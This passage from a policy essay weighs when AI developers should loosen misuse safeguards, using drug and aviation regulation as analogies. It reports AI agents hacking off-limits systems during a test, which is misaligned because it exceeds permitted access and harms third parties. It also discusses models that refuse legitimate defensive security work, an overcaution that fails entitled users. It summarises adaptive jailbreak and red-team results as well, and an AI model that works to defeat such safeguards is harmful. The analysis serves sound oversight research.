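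The agency also knew who had taken each drug. Researchers could compare 197 cancer deaths with 206 only because medical records identified both the patients who had used becaplermin and similar patients who hadn't. The restrictions allowed this because people could still get the drugs under a warning or with a blood test. A complete ban would have produced far less information, as happened with blood donation by gay and bisexual men.

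Scheduled assessments seem to have mattered less. Boxed warnings don't come with scheduled assessments, and Pfizer had to request the decision on varenicline. The clozapine programme went through repeated assessments, but it ended only after serious technical failures and a vote by outside advisers.

In all five cases the FDA replaced the strict rule with a milder one. An AI company could do the same, for example by answering a previously blocked question with a warning while continuing to monitor the subject. That would suit cases where the main danger is that a user misunderstands the answer, but it would do nothing to stop a user who wants to cause harm.

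### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug doesn't change after approval. Clozapine is the same molecule now as it was in 1990, so 35 years of records are all evidence about the same drug. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Fable 5 within three months. EAGLES recruited patients for more than three years, and an AI study that slow would produce results about a model that few people still used. Evidence about older models may still help, but someone has to argue that it applies to the new one.

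Patients also generally don't try to defeat a drug's safeguards, although some people crush opioid tablets that manufacturers designed to release the drug slowly. A test for the blood disorder that clozapine can cause doesn't make the disorder more likely. But attackers study an AI classifier for weaknesses and tell each other what works, so a classifier that missed very little last year could miss a great deal next week, even if the company hasn't loosened anything.

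Harm from a drug is easier to count than harm from an AI model. A patient whose white blood cells disappear goes to a hospital, where a doctor can ask what the patient has been taking. The victim of a crime planned with an AI model usually doesn't know that a model was involved. Developers hope the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, will never happen, so they would need ways to estimate those risks without counting cases.

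Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. Someone with advanced cancer can reasonably accept a dangerous treatment because they also get the benefit. When an AI company unblocks a subject, its users get the benefit, but people who never agreed to the change may bear the risk. That justifies requiring stronger evidence than for most drugs, at least where the possible harm is very large.

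Finally, the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it regulates. Pfizer could ask for a weaker warning but couldn't approve it, and the FDA refused one request before the better evidence arrived. Each time Anthropic loosened Fable 5's restrictions, it made the request, judged the evidence and approved the change. Unlike the other differences, this one doesn't come from the technology, and a company could reduce it by letting an outside body see the results and reject the change.

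## How much evidence a loosening step needs

An outside body that can reject a company's change to its safeguards would need a standard for judging the change. That standard should depend mainly on how bad the worst outcome could be. A rough test may be enough if the possible harm is limited. If the harm could be catastrophic, no test can measure the risk directly, and the strongest evidence a developer can offer is that the change doesn't let more harmful requests through.

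### Weighing harmless answers against harmful ones

A company that considers only its own interests lifts a restriction when the revenue exceeds the expected cost of being blamed. If it counted everyone's gains and losses, it would use a similar rule with different quantities:

**Loosen if F × v > M × q × D**

F is the number of false positives the step removes each year, and v is the average value of answering one of those questions. M is the number of misses the step adds each year, q is the chance that an added miss leads to serious harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and D is the size of that harm.

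Suppose a developer wants to stop blocking most questions about getting back into locked phones and online accounts. (The figures in these examples are invented.) The model would answer a million more harmless questions a year, worth $2 each, and 500 more harmful ones. If 1 in 50 of the harmful answers leads to a theft that costs the victim $5,000, the change causes ten thefts and $50,000 of harm, against a benefit of $2 million. The developer doesn't need a precise count of the additional harmful answers, because the change would still be worthwhile with 30 times as many.

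Now suppose the questions are about dangerous pathogens. The harmless answers are worth $10 each, because some go to doctors and researchers. There are again 500 added misses, but the harm is now a pandemic that costs $10 trillion.

| | Benefit (F × v) | Added misses (M) | Chance of harm (q) | Cost (D) | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked phones | $2m | 500 | 1 in 50 | $5,000 | $50,000 | Loosen |
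| Pathogens, higher guess | $10m | 500 | 1 in 100 million | $10 trillion | $50m | Keep |
| Pathogens, lower guess | $10m | 500 | 1 in 1 billion | $10 trillion | $5m | Loosen |

The decision about pathogens depends on whether q is 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion, and nobody knows how to tell which it is. But a developer can collect evidence about M. If the change adds no misses, the expected harm is zero whatever q and D are.

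The rule leaves out the value of waiting for better information, so the benefits of a step that can't be undone should exceed the expected harm by a clear margin. It also uses an average for v, which doesn't show that a few of the blocked questions may matter enormously, for example by speeding up a vaccine.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate the harm in more detail for an imaginary developer. They multiply the number of people who try to cause a disaster each year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it would then do. The chance of success depends on how long each attacker keeps trying. They then subtract the risk that would exist without the AI model. In this calculation, safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down.

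Suppose ten people a year attempt a disaster, and each needs 100 dangerous answers from a model. At five answers a day, that takes 20 days. Getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, and only one attacker in ten would persist for all 60. If each attacker who finishes has a 2% chance of success, the expected number of disasters is 0.02 a year (10 × 0.1 × 0.02). Now suppose a looser safeguard adds only 10 days instead of 40, which cuts the total to 30. If three in ten attackers would persist that long, the expected number rises to 0.06 a year. Loosening the safeguard triples the risk, even though most attackers would still give up.

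Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It treats attempts as independent, and it suits harms that take weeks of work much better than harms that need only a few answers. It is still useful because a developer using it has to write down each guess, which lets critics dispute them one at a time.

### How many tests it takes

A developer that sends its classifier 300 harmful requests and finds no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out any lower rate. This limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. The developer would need 3,000 clean tests to lower the limit to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

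When the testing firm Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1, it got no useful answers to 100 harmful questions. By the rule of three, that result excludes only success rates above 3%.

Comparing two versions of a classifier takes many more tests than checking one. The usual formula for the number of harmful requests each version needs is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For miss rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests for each version.

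| Miss rate before and after | Harmful requests needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The fewer requests a safeguard misses, the more tests it takes to detect that its miss rate has doubled. If the rate rises from 1% to 2%, a developer that tests each version on 100 requests should expect about one miss from the old version and two from the new one, and will almost always report "no significant difference". To avoid this, the developer can decide in advance on the largest increase it would accept, then show that its results rule out anything larger.

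Sending the same requests to both versions reduces the number of requests needed to compare them. The developer then counts only the requests that the old version blocked and the new one lets through. If the new version never catches anything the old one missed, about 800 requests are enough to detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share let through. This condition always holds when the developer loosens the threshold of an unchanged classifier, so a developer that does this has little excuse for not measuring the rise.

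Even very large tests can produce too few failures to compare. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious holes in 695,000 attempts on Anthropic's older classifier system and one in about 198,000 on the newest. If the two systems were equally weak, a gap at least this large in the newest one's favour would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Two designs the team built in between had two holes in 226,000 attempts and five in 569,000, which are too few to show that the newest is safer than either. The newest also refused slightly more ordinary traffic, 0.05% compared with 0.038% and 0.036%. Its clearest advantage over those two designs was needing far less computing.

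### Why attackers break the arithmetic

These calculations assume that each test is an independent draw from the requests the classifier will face. Ordinary traffic fits that assumption fairly well, but attacks don't, because an attacker sees what the classifier blocked and changes the next attempt. A thousand variations on one failed idea therefore add little evidence beyond the first, and once an idea works, many attackers can reuse it.

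Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team tailored its attacks to each defence and got past most defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but let through more than 95% of the attacks designed for them. The team used ample computing power and attacked each defence separately, so these figures don't predict how well a company's layered safeguards would hold up. They do show that a low miss rate on a fixed list is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

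*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Averaged across several defences on one small model, the highest success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted to the defence. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

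*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most relevant figures for Anthropic's models. An automated attacker worked through 7,826 harmful aims, and a panel of five AI models judged the answers. On Fable 5, attacks from fixed templates succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. An attack that adapted to the model's replies succeeded on 5.02% of the aims, more than 100 times as often. A developer that ran only the fixed attacks would have measured their success rate precisely but missed the much higher rate for adaptive attacks.

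Franco also found that Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5. The two kinds of attack used on all the models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. With 15,652 attempts on each model, these differences are too large to be due to chance. But Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by the time Fable 5.1 came out, so some of the increase may be due to a better attacker. Fable 5.1 also replied to 76.4% of the attempts, compared with only 56.1% for Fable 5, so it had more opportunities to fail.

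This result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in cybersecurity. Franco's list covers topics from copyright to financial advice, and neither Fable model revealed much about exploit development or ransomware. Fable 5.1's weak areas included white-collar crime and psychological manipulation. Protection can therefore hold steady in the area a company tests while declining elsewhere.

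The skill of the attackers also matters. In 569,000 attempts on one of the intermediate designs, people in Anthropic's paid testing programme found no technique that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Developers can compensate by giving their red team, the people they ask to attack their safeguards, more help than a real attacker would have. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told their testers how the classifier system was built. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends such advantages and suggests keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to keep the two groups from overlooking the same weakness. For a loosening step, the fairest test gives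 the same attackers equal time on the old and new versions without telling them which is which. This can show whether the new version is easier to break, though it won't give a real-world miss rate.

### How aviation regulators loosened a limit by threshold

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from an airport as shutdowns of a single engine became rarer. If one engine fails over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other, and if that one fails too, everyone on board may die. Such double failures are too rare for regulators to set rules by counting them, so the FAA counted single shutdowns, which are much more common and seldom hurt anyone.

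The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit to 1936, when operators had to show that a route had landing fields at least every 100 miles. A 1953 rule required aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed with one engine out. The FAA exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964. In 1977 it allowed some twin-engine flights in the Caribbean to go 75 minutes from an airport, and in 1985 it created a general programme, known as ETOPS, for flights that go farther from an airport.

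| Year | Permitted time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 (as given in the 1988 guidance) | 20,000 engine-hours |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| 2007 | More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) explains how an aircraft moved up a level. Each combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA would consider it. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that much flying produces about five shutdowns, so the FAA had real shutdowns to examine. It studied the cause of each one and listed the repairs and procedures that should prevent a repeat. After a year at 120 minutes, the combination could qualify for 180. Each airline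 also needed its own year at 120.

After it gave approval, the FAA checked every month the average shutdown rate over the previous 12 months for all aircraft of that type worldwide. If the rate rose above the limit, the agency asked the manufacturers what they were doing about it, and it could withdraw the approval.

A simplified calculation shows why counting shutdowns was enough. On an eight-hour flight at the 0.02 rate, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is 16 in 50,000, and the chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 in 50,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about 1 flight in 52 million. To confirm that figure directly, the FAA would have needed about 156 million flights without a double failure. At the 2004 rate of roughly 1,000 flights a day, that would have taken more than 400 years.

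After the loosening, twin-engine flights under the programme rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once thought was the best achievable. The agency credits its own design and maintenance requirements for much of the improvement. Manufacturers knew what rate would earn them longer routes, so they had a reason to improve their engines. An AI company that published the miss rate at which it would unblock a subject could give its own engineers a similar target.

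The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the engines fail independently, which stopped holding for some Boeing 787s in 2018. Rolls-Royce had found that certain compressor blades in its Trent 1000 engines vibrated at high thrust and could crack. If one engine failed, the pilot would have to run the other harder, which made a second failure much more likely. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect the day it was published, without the usual prior comment period, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. According to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), the order cut the permitted time from 330 minutes to 140. A second notice in the Federal Register (2018) replaced the details nine days later, after Boeing revised its figures.

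AI safeguards could easily have the same weakness. An attacker may have to get past the model's refusal training, then the classifier, then account monitoring, but someone skilled enough to defeat one layer is more likely to defeat the next. If a developer estimates the risk by multiplying the three small chances together, the true risk may be far higher.

The FAA also had to avoid overreacting to small numbers. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown gives that fleet a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is above the 0.01 limit, and keeps it there for a year. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA therefore said that it wouldn't revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate, and would first look for a common cause. An AI developer that finds one serious hole in a short test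 also has too little data to estimate a rate reliably.

A year at each level would be too slow for AI models that companies replace every few months. Boeing had a similar objection with its new 777. In 1994, the FAA agreed to special conditions that let the aircraft qualify for 180 minutes as soon as it was certified, without the usual service record (Federal Register, 2003). In exchange, the FAA required rigorous ground and flight tests, and proof that the 777 didn't share the design flaws that had caused trouble in earlier aircraft. An AI developer could similarly show that every hole found in its previous classifier is closed in the new one.

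Engine failures, however, aren't caused by people searching for weaknesses, and airlines notice every shutdown. A developer doesn't notice most of its misses, so its count of failures will be much less complete than the FAA's. The FAA also never relied on the shutdown rate alone. For example, it required cargo fire suppression systems to last through the longest permitted diversion.

### What a developer could publish for one step

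Five kinds of data would let outsiders judge most loosening steps.

| Data | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Misses and false positives on a fixed test set, before and after | Whether the classifier became more accurate or only laxer | How it will do against new attacks |
| Red-team effort and findings for both versions | How hard each version is to break | That better attackers would also fail |
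| Results from a limited rollout | What ordinary users gain | What rare attackers will do |
| Confirmed misuse | That some harm happened | That no other harm happened |
| What weaker models already offer | How much a single answer adds | How much many answers add together |

A fixed test set is the easiest of these to run and the most direct check on the claim that false positives fell without a rise in misses. Anthropic reported only half of this comparison for its August change to Fable 5's biology classifier, although it described biological misuse as potentially catastrophic in the same announcement. The developer has to keep the test requests out of the classifier's training data, or the classifier may learn the test. It should also explain who decided which answers were harmful, because judges can differ widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language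 Models*, five AI judges rated the same 6,840 attempts, and the strictest rated 66.5% of them harmful while the most lenient rated 20% harmful.

Red-team results are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the testers put in. Clymer and colleagues suggest plotting the total number of harmful requests each tester has got answered against the hours they have worked. Comparing these curves for the old and new versions would show how much time the loosening saves an attacker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest system in Anthropic's classifier research, and none found a technique that got all eight forbidden questions answered in reasonable detail. If the hours were independent, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one such discovery per 580 hours, which is roughly three and a half months of full-time work for one person.

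Findings also differ in how much they matter. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack with it takes, and how easily others could obtain it. If a developer published these scores with its findings, readers could tell ten trivial jailbreaks from one dangerous one. The developer would be scoring its own failures, though, so an outside tester should check a sample.

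A developer can start a rollout without changing anything for users by running the new classifier on real traffic while the old one still decides what to allow, and recording where they disagree. Cunningham's team tested its newest system this way for a month. Reviewers can then read a random sample of the requests that only the new version would allow. If they read 3,000 and find none harmful, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests are harmful. The rule of three works well here because ordinary requests are close to independent. But if the new version would allow a million more requests a year, up to 1,000 of them could still be harmful, and reviewers may not recognise a carefully disguised one.

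The next stage is to give the looser version to a small, random share of users. This shows whether people get more useful answers and whether they come back with questions they had stopped asking, but it shows very little about attackers. If one user in a million wants to cause a disaster, a trial with 100,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including even one.

Confirmed cases of misuse are the most concrete evidence for restoring a restriction, but a low count of them is the weakest evidence for lifting one, because the count depends on how hard the company looks. It can rise because monitoring improved or fall because the company cut its investigators. A company that publishes a count should therefore report how much traffic it examined and how.

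A comparison with weaker models addresses q in the decision rule, since an answer people can already get elsewhere adds little harm. Anthropic made this comparison during Fable 5's suspension in June, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in dispute. That was strong evidence about this exploit, but not about what a skilled person could achieve with hundreds of answers from the stronger model. The testers also knew which flaw to look for, and finding it may be the difficult part.

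If every developer compares its models only with other developers' models, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Also comparing them with textbooks and ordinary search results would make this less likely.

### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

Companies often mention that they have seen no serious incidents, which is almost no evidence that a rare catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose one expert thinks a loosened restriction adds a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, and an observer finds them equally believable. The first expert gave a year without catastrophe a 99% chance and the second gave it 99.99%, so after one such year the observer should lower the first expert's chance of being right from 50% to 49.8%. After ten such years, it would still be 47.5%.

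The two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, which could easily decide whether the restriction should stay. A developer that waits for incidents to resolve the disagreement will learn the answer only if the pessimist is right and a serious incident occurs.

Counting smaller failures, as the FAA did, is a better approach. A developer can track how often testers find serious holes, how long each one takes to find, and how often real users get partway to a dangerous answer. These events are common enough to measure, and a rise in them would be a warning. But while the FAA could calculate roughly how often single shutdowns would lead to double ones, nobody has a comparable formula for how often a hole in a classifier would lead to a pandemic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating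 this to overall risk needs more research.

Demanding proof that the risk of catastrophe is low would therefore keep a restriction in place forever, whether or not it helped. Anthropic set itself a question of this kind with Claude Opus 4 and never answered it. A developer can realistically meet a narrower standard by showing that the new version misses no more than the old one, within a margin set in advance, on the same requests and against equally determined attackers. This doesn't require estimating q or D. The standard suits a more accurate classifier and would rule out a laxer threshold that lets more dangerous requests through.

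Passing the test once isn't enough, because attackers keep learning. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to continue for as long as the model is available. They also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards. The risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because each attacker still had a lot of work to do, so a developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have had enough time. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and a harm that takes only a few days to carry out would leave no time to respond.

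A developer can't use the narrower standard to justify forbidding fewer questions, because that step lets the model answer questions the developer used to consider dangerous. For some of those questions, the developer can show that the answers are already easy to find. It often can't show this for specialised work in virology or toxicology. A better classifier won't help when a vaccine researcher and an attacker would type the same words, so the developer then needs evidence about the person asking.

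## Loosening for verified users first

Trusted access programmes collect that evidence by vetting users in advance. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI admitted many more people to their cybersecurity programmes and gave them stronger models. But finding vulnerabilities in source code was the only ability that clearly passed from vetted users to the public. The companies' biology programmes were much harder to enter.

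### How vetting works

Researchers can apply to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme alone, or an administrator can apply for a whole organisation. Both describe the work they do. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.

Applicants must prove more as the work becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits, and a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

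Approved users get looser cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the biology safeguards stay the same. Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. By default, Anthropic retains their data so that its staff can review automated warnings. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

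OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, began as Trusted Access for Cyber. One tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the classifiers around a general-purpose model, and the other, Daybreak Red, offers models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

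Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests because the model's training still led it to refuse them. The test left out routine defensive work, where Blue access probably helps much more. But the result shows that a company can admit thousands of people to a programme without giving some of them the abilities they joined for.

### Size and growth

| Programme | Entry conditions | Reported size | Change during 2026 |
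|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Anthropic chose the participants | A few companies | Merged into the Cyber Verification Program in October |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Identity checks and secure accounts, plus proof of relevant work for higher tiers | No figure | One level of access became three, and Mythos models were added |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted professionals, starting with US organisations | No figure | First participants enrolled by September |
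| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak (OpenAI) | Identity checks, secure accounts and a stated purpose, with separate approval for Red | Thousands of people in 2,000 organisations and workspaces | Grew from a pilot that began in February |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program (OpenAI) | A service agreement with OpenAI, plus biosafety and security checks | No figure | Still for select institutions |

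OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has the clearest record of growth. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that offered more permissive models by invitation only. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, TestingCatalog reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September it had reached 2,000 organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The programme clearly grew a lot, though the two counts aren't directly comparable because one organisation can have several workspaces.

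Vetted users also gained more abilities. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing their requests. OpenAI's next cyber model completed 95.0% of the advanced requests in the test.

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Neowin contrasted Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to "a select few companies" with OpenAI's wider release. In October, Anthropic merged that group into the Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

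Anthropic also relaxed an entry condition. Its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements stopped Anthropic from retaining their data. By December, organisations with a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos could keep it while using the programme internally. Account security became stricter, however, which makes sense because an attacker who steals a vetted account avoids the vetting. From 15 December, even the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived access keys. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

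### What happened to Astra's restricted functions

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI expected the safeguards on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. The model was the first that OpenAI had placed in its Critical category for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue.

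Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI promised to widen access beyond these testers once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but it gave no date and no test for deciding when the calibration was right.

OpenAI began widening access about nine weeks later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that on 5 November OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. The same day, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, to selected Red customers, and opened the three-month-old GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Red. If OpenAI continues this pattern, most vetted users will keep getting stronger models, but a smaller group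 will get each one first.

OpenAI did publish evidence about one danger, that its models might hack systems that are off limits. In July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a test. OpenAI then built a test that surrounded a hard task with services that were easy to hack but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

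That result concerns what the model does when its user means no harm. It doesn't show whether anyone misused Astra during the restricted release. Neither Riley nor Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports any findings from the Astra testers. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI widened access, but not that it had met its own condition.

### What vetting achieves, and what it can't prove

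As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 200 requests for a working exploit comes from an attacker, and that a company answers only the requests that pass vetting. If vetting lets through 80% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the attackers' requests, about 1 in 3,200 of the requests the company answers will come from an attacker.

Vetting also helps the people whom false positives hurt most. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. During the July attack, according to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Trusted access would have helped only if Hugging Face had got the right approval before the attack.

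A company can also learn from vetted users which harmless requests its classifiers block. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic invited an approved user to report wrongly blocked work through a form and promised that staff would review the specific block. The email shows that approved users still run into false positives. Anthropic has already checked these users' work, so their reports are better evidence of false positives than anonymous complaints, and Anthropic could use them to improve the classifier for everyone.

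But a low rate of misuse among vetted users is weak evidence of what would happen if the company opened the same functions to everyone. In the example above, attackers would send about three of every 10,000 vetted requests, compared with 50 of every 10,000 public ones. Vetted users also know that the company has checked their identity and can review what they do, so those with bad intentions have more reason to behave. Evidence about the model's own behavior applies better to public use. If the model tends to attack systems that its user put off limits, it will probably do so for members of the public too.

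### Who can't get in, or won't apply

The ./techtipsy blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a developer asking Claude to look for security problems in their own product. Claude found one, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The developer objected to waiting days for approval and handing over an ID, and instead used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The post overstates some of the conditions, since Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and lets some organisations keep their data exemptions. But the developer doesn't mention applying, and counts of rejected applications don't include people who were put off applying.

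Decisions on higher tiers take longer. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, but in December high demand was causing delays. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if they qualify.

New and small firms face more obstacles. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or work document. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. OpenAI, by contrast, offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals in August. It also committed $1 billion to training, support and subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States, but a subsidy doesn't help anyone who fails the checks.

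Some people outside the United States have also had to wait. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit others. Its December terms for the cybersecurity programme list no nationality requirement, so it may have dropped that limit. A Hacker News commenter in a country where OpenAI sells its products complained of failing the company's verification and getting no explanation or way to appeal. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but applicants who get no reasons can't tell whether a rule or a mistake excluded them.

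Vetted users also give up some privacy, and the terms can change after they join. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with their businesses. OpenAI then clarified that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent misuse. Trusted access depends on monitoring, so users must lose some privacy, but a company can monitor for misuse without training its models on the data.

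### Is it a stage or a substitute?

Only one of the companies' two main reasons for trusted access suggests that it should be temporary. OpenAI argued in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, so defenders should get them before attackers did. Once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, or defenders have fixed the most serious flaws, the companies have much less reason to keep the public out.

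The other reason for limiting access to verified users is that a company often can't tell from a request what it is for. That will still be true in ten years, so it would justify a permanent programme, much as some drugs still require certified prescribers decades after approval. A company that gives this reason shouldn't describe the programme as a step towards general access.

Trusted access for finding vulnerabilities was a step toward wider access. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders in April, and in September it let every Fable user search source code for flaws. It defended the wider permission partly by pointing to what other models could already do, which fits the head-start argument. The experience of vetted users may have had little to do with the decision.

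For penetration testing and writing exploits, trusted access has so far been a substitute for loosening restrictions for everyone. Anthropic still blocks both on the public Fable models and has built a system of tiers, user limits and contracts that looks permanent for people who need them. OpenAI promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions for all Astra users, but for advanced cyber work it promised only wider access through Daybreak.

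In biology, verified access looks even more like a substitute for loosening the rules for the public. Exempting hundreds of people from the older biology classifiers didn't lead to looser public rules when Fable 5 arrived, and Anthropic still limits professional biologists to its Opus models. Its new programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants by September, with wider enrolment due "soon". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives more detailed answers on dual-use subjects to approved institutions, which must request an application through an account representative. OpenAI doesn't describe the programme as a step towards giving the public those answers.

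A successful trusted-access programme can also weaken a company's reasons to loosen the restriction for everyone else. Suppose lifting a restriction would bring in $25 million a year and add $20 million in expected incident costs. The company would lift it. But if trusted access already earns $18 million from the customers who most need the blocked functions, lifting the restriction for everyone would add only $7 million in revenue, less than the expected costs, so the company would keep the restriction. This incentive is realistic, since Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

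Keeping the restriction for everyone else may still be right when the possible harm is severe, because vetted users get most of the benefit at much lower risk. But legitimate users who can't pass the checks or won't apply remain restricted. The company also hears from them least, because its best-organised critics already have access.

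## Writing a commitment to loosen that outsiders can check

A company can't know at launch what later tests will show, but it can promise to run them by a set date, decide by a rule it has already published, and report the result whatever it is. The main safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover when to add safeguards in much more detail than when to remove them, so a company making such a promise would have to write most of it from scratch.

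### What each part is for

The commitment should name the restriction and the subjects that will stay blocked. Otherwise a company can say it has loosened the restriction when it has only made the block less annoying, for example by sending blocked requests to a better fallback model. It should also cover any model that replaces the current one, so that the promise outlasts the current model. Anthropic's promise to reconsider Claude Opus 4's protections lapsed when Anthropic retired that model.

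The company needs to record the measure's starting values for both false positives and misses at launch, so that it can't pick a flattering baseline later. Anthropic's September figure for cybersecurity blocks is hard to interpret because its baseline is unclear.

A review date prevents endless delay. The company should have to publish a decision by that date, but not necessarily loosen the restriction, because a deadline for loosening may lead it to rush the tests. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public record of its policy changes that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days late because its teams were improving the evaluations. It then doubled the interval between rounds to six months.

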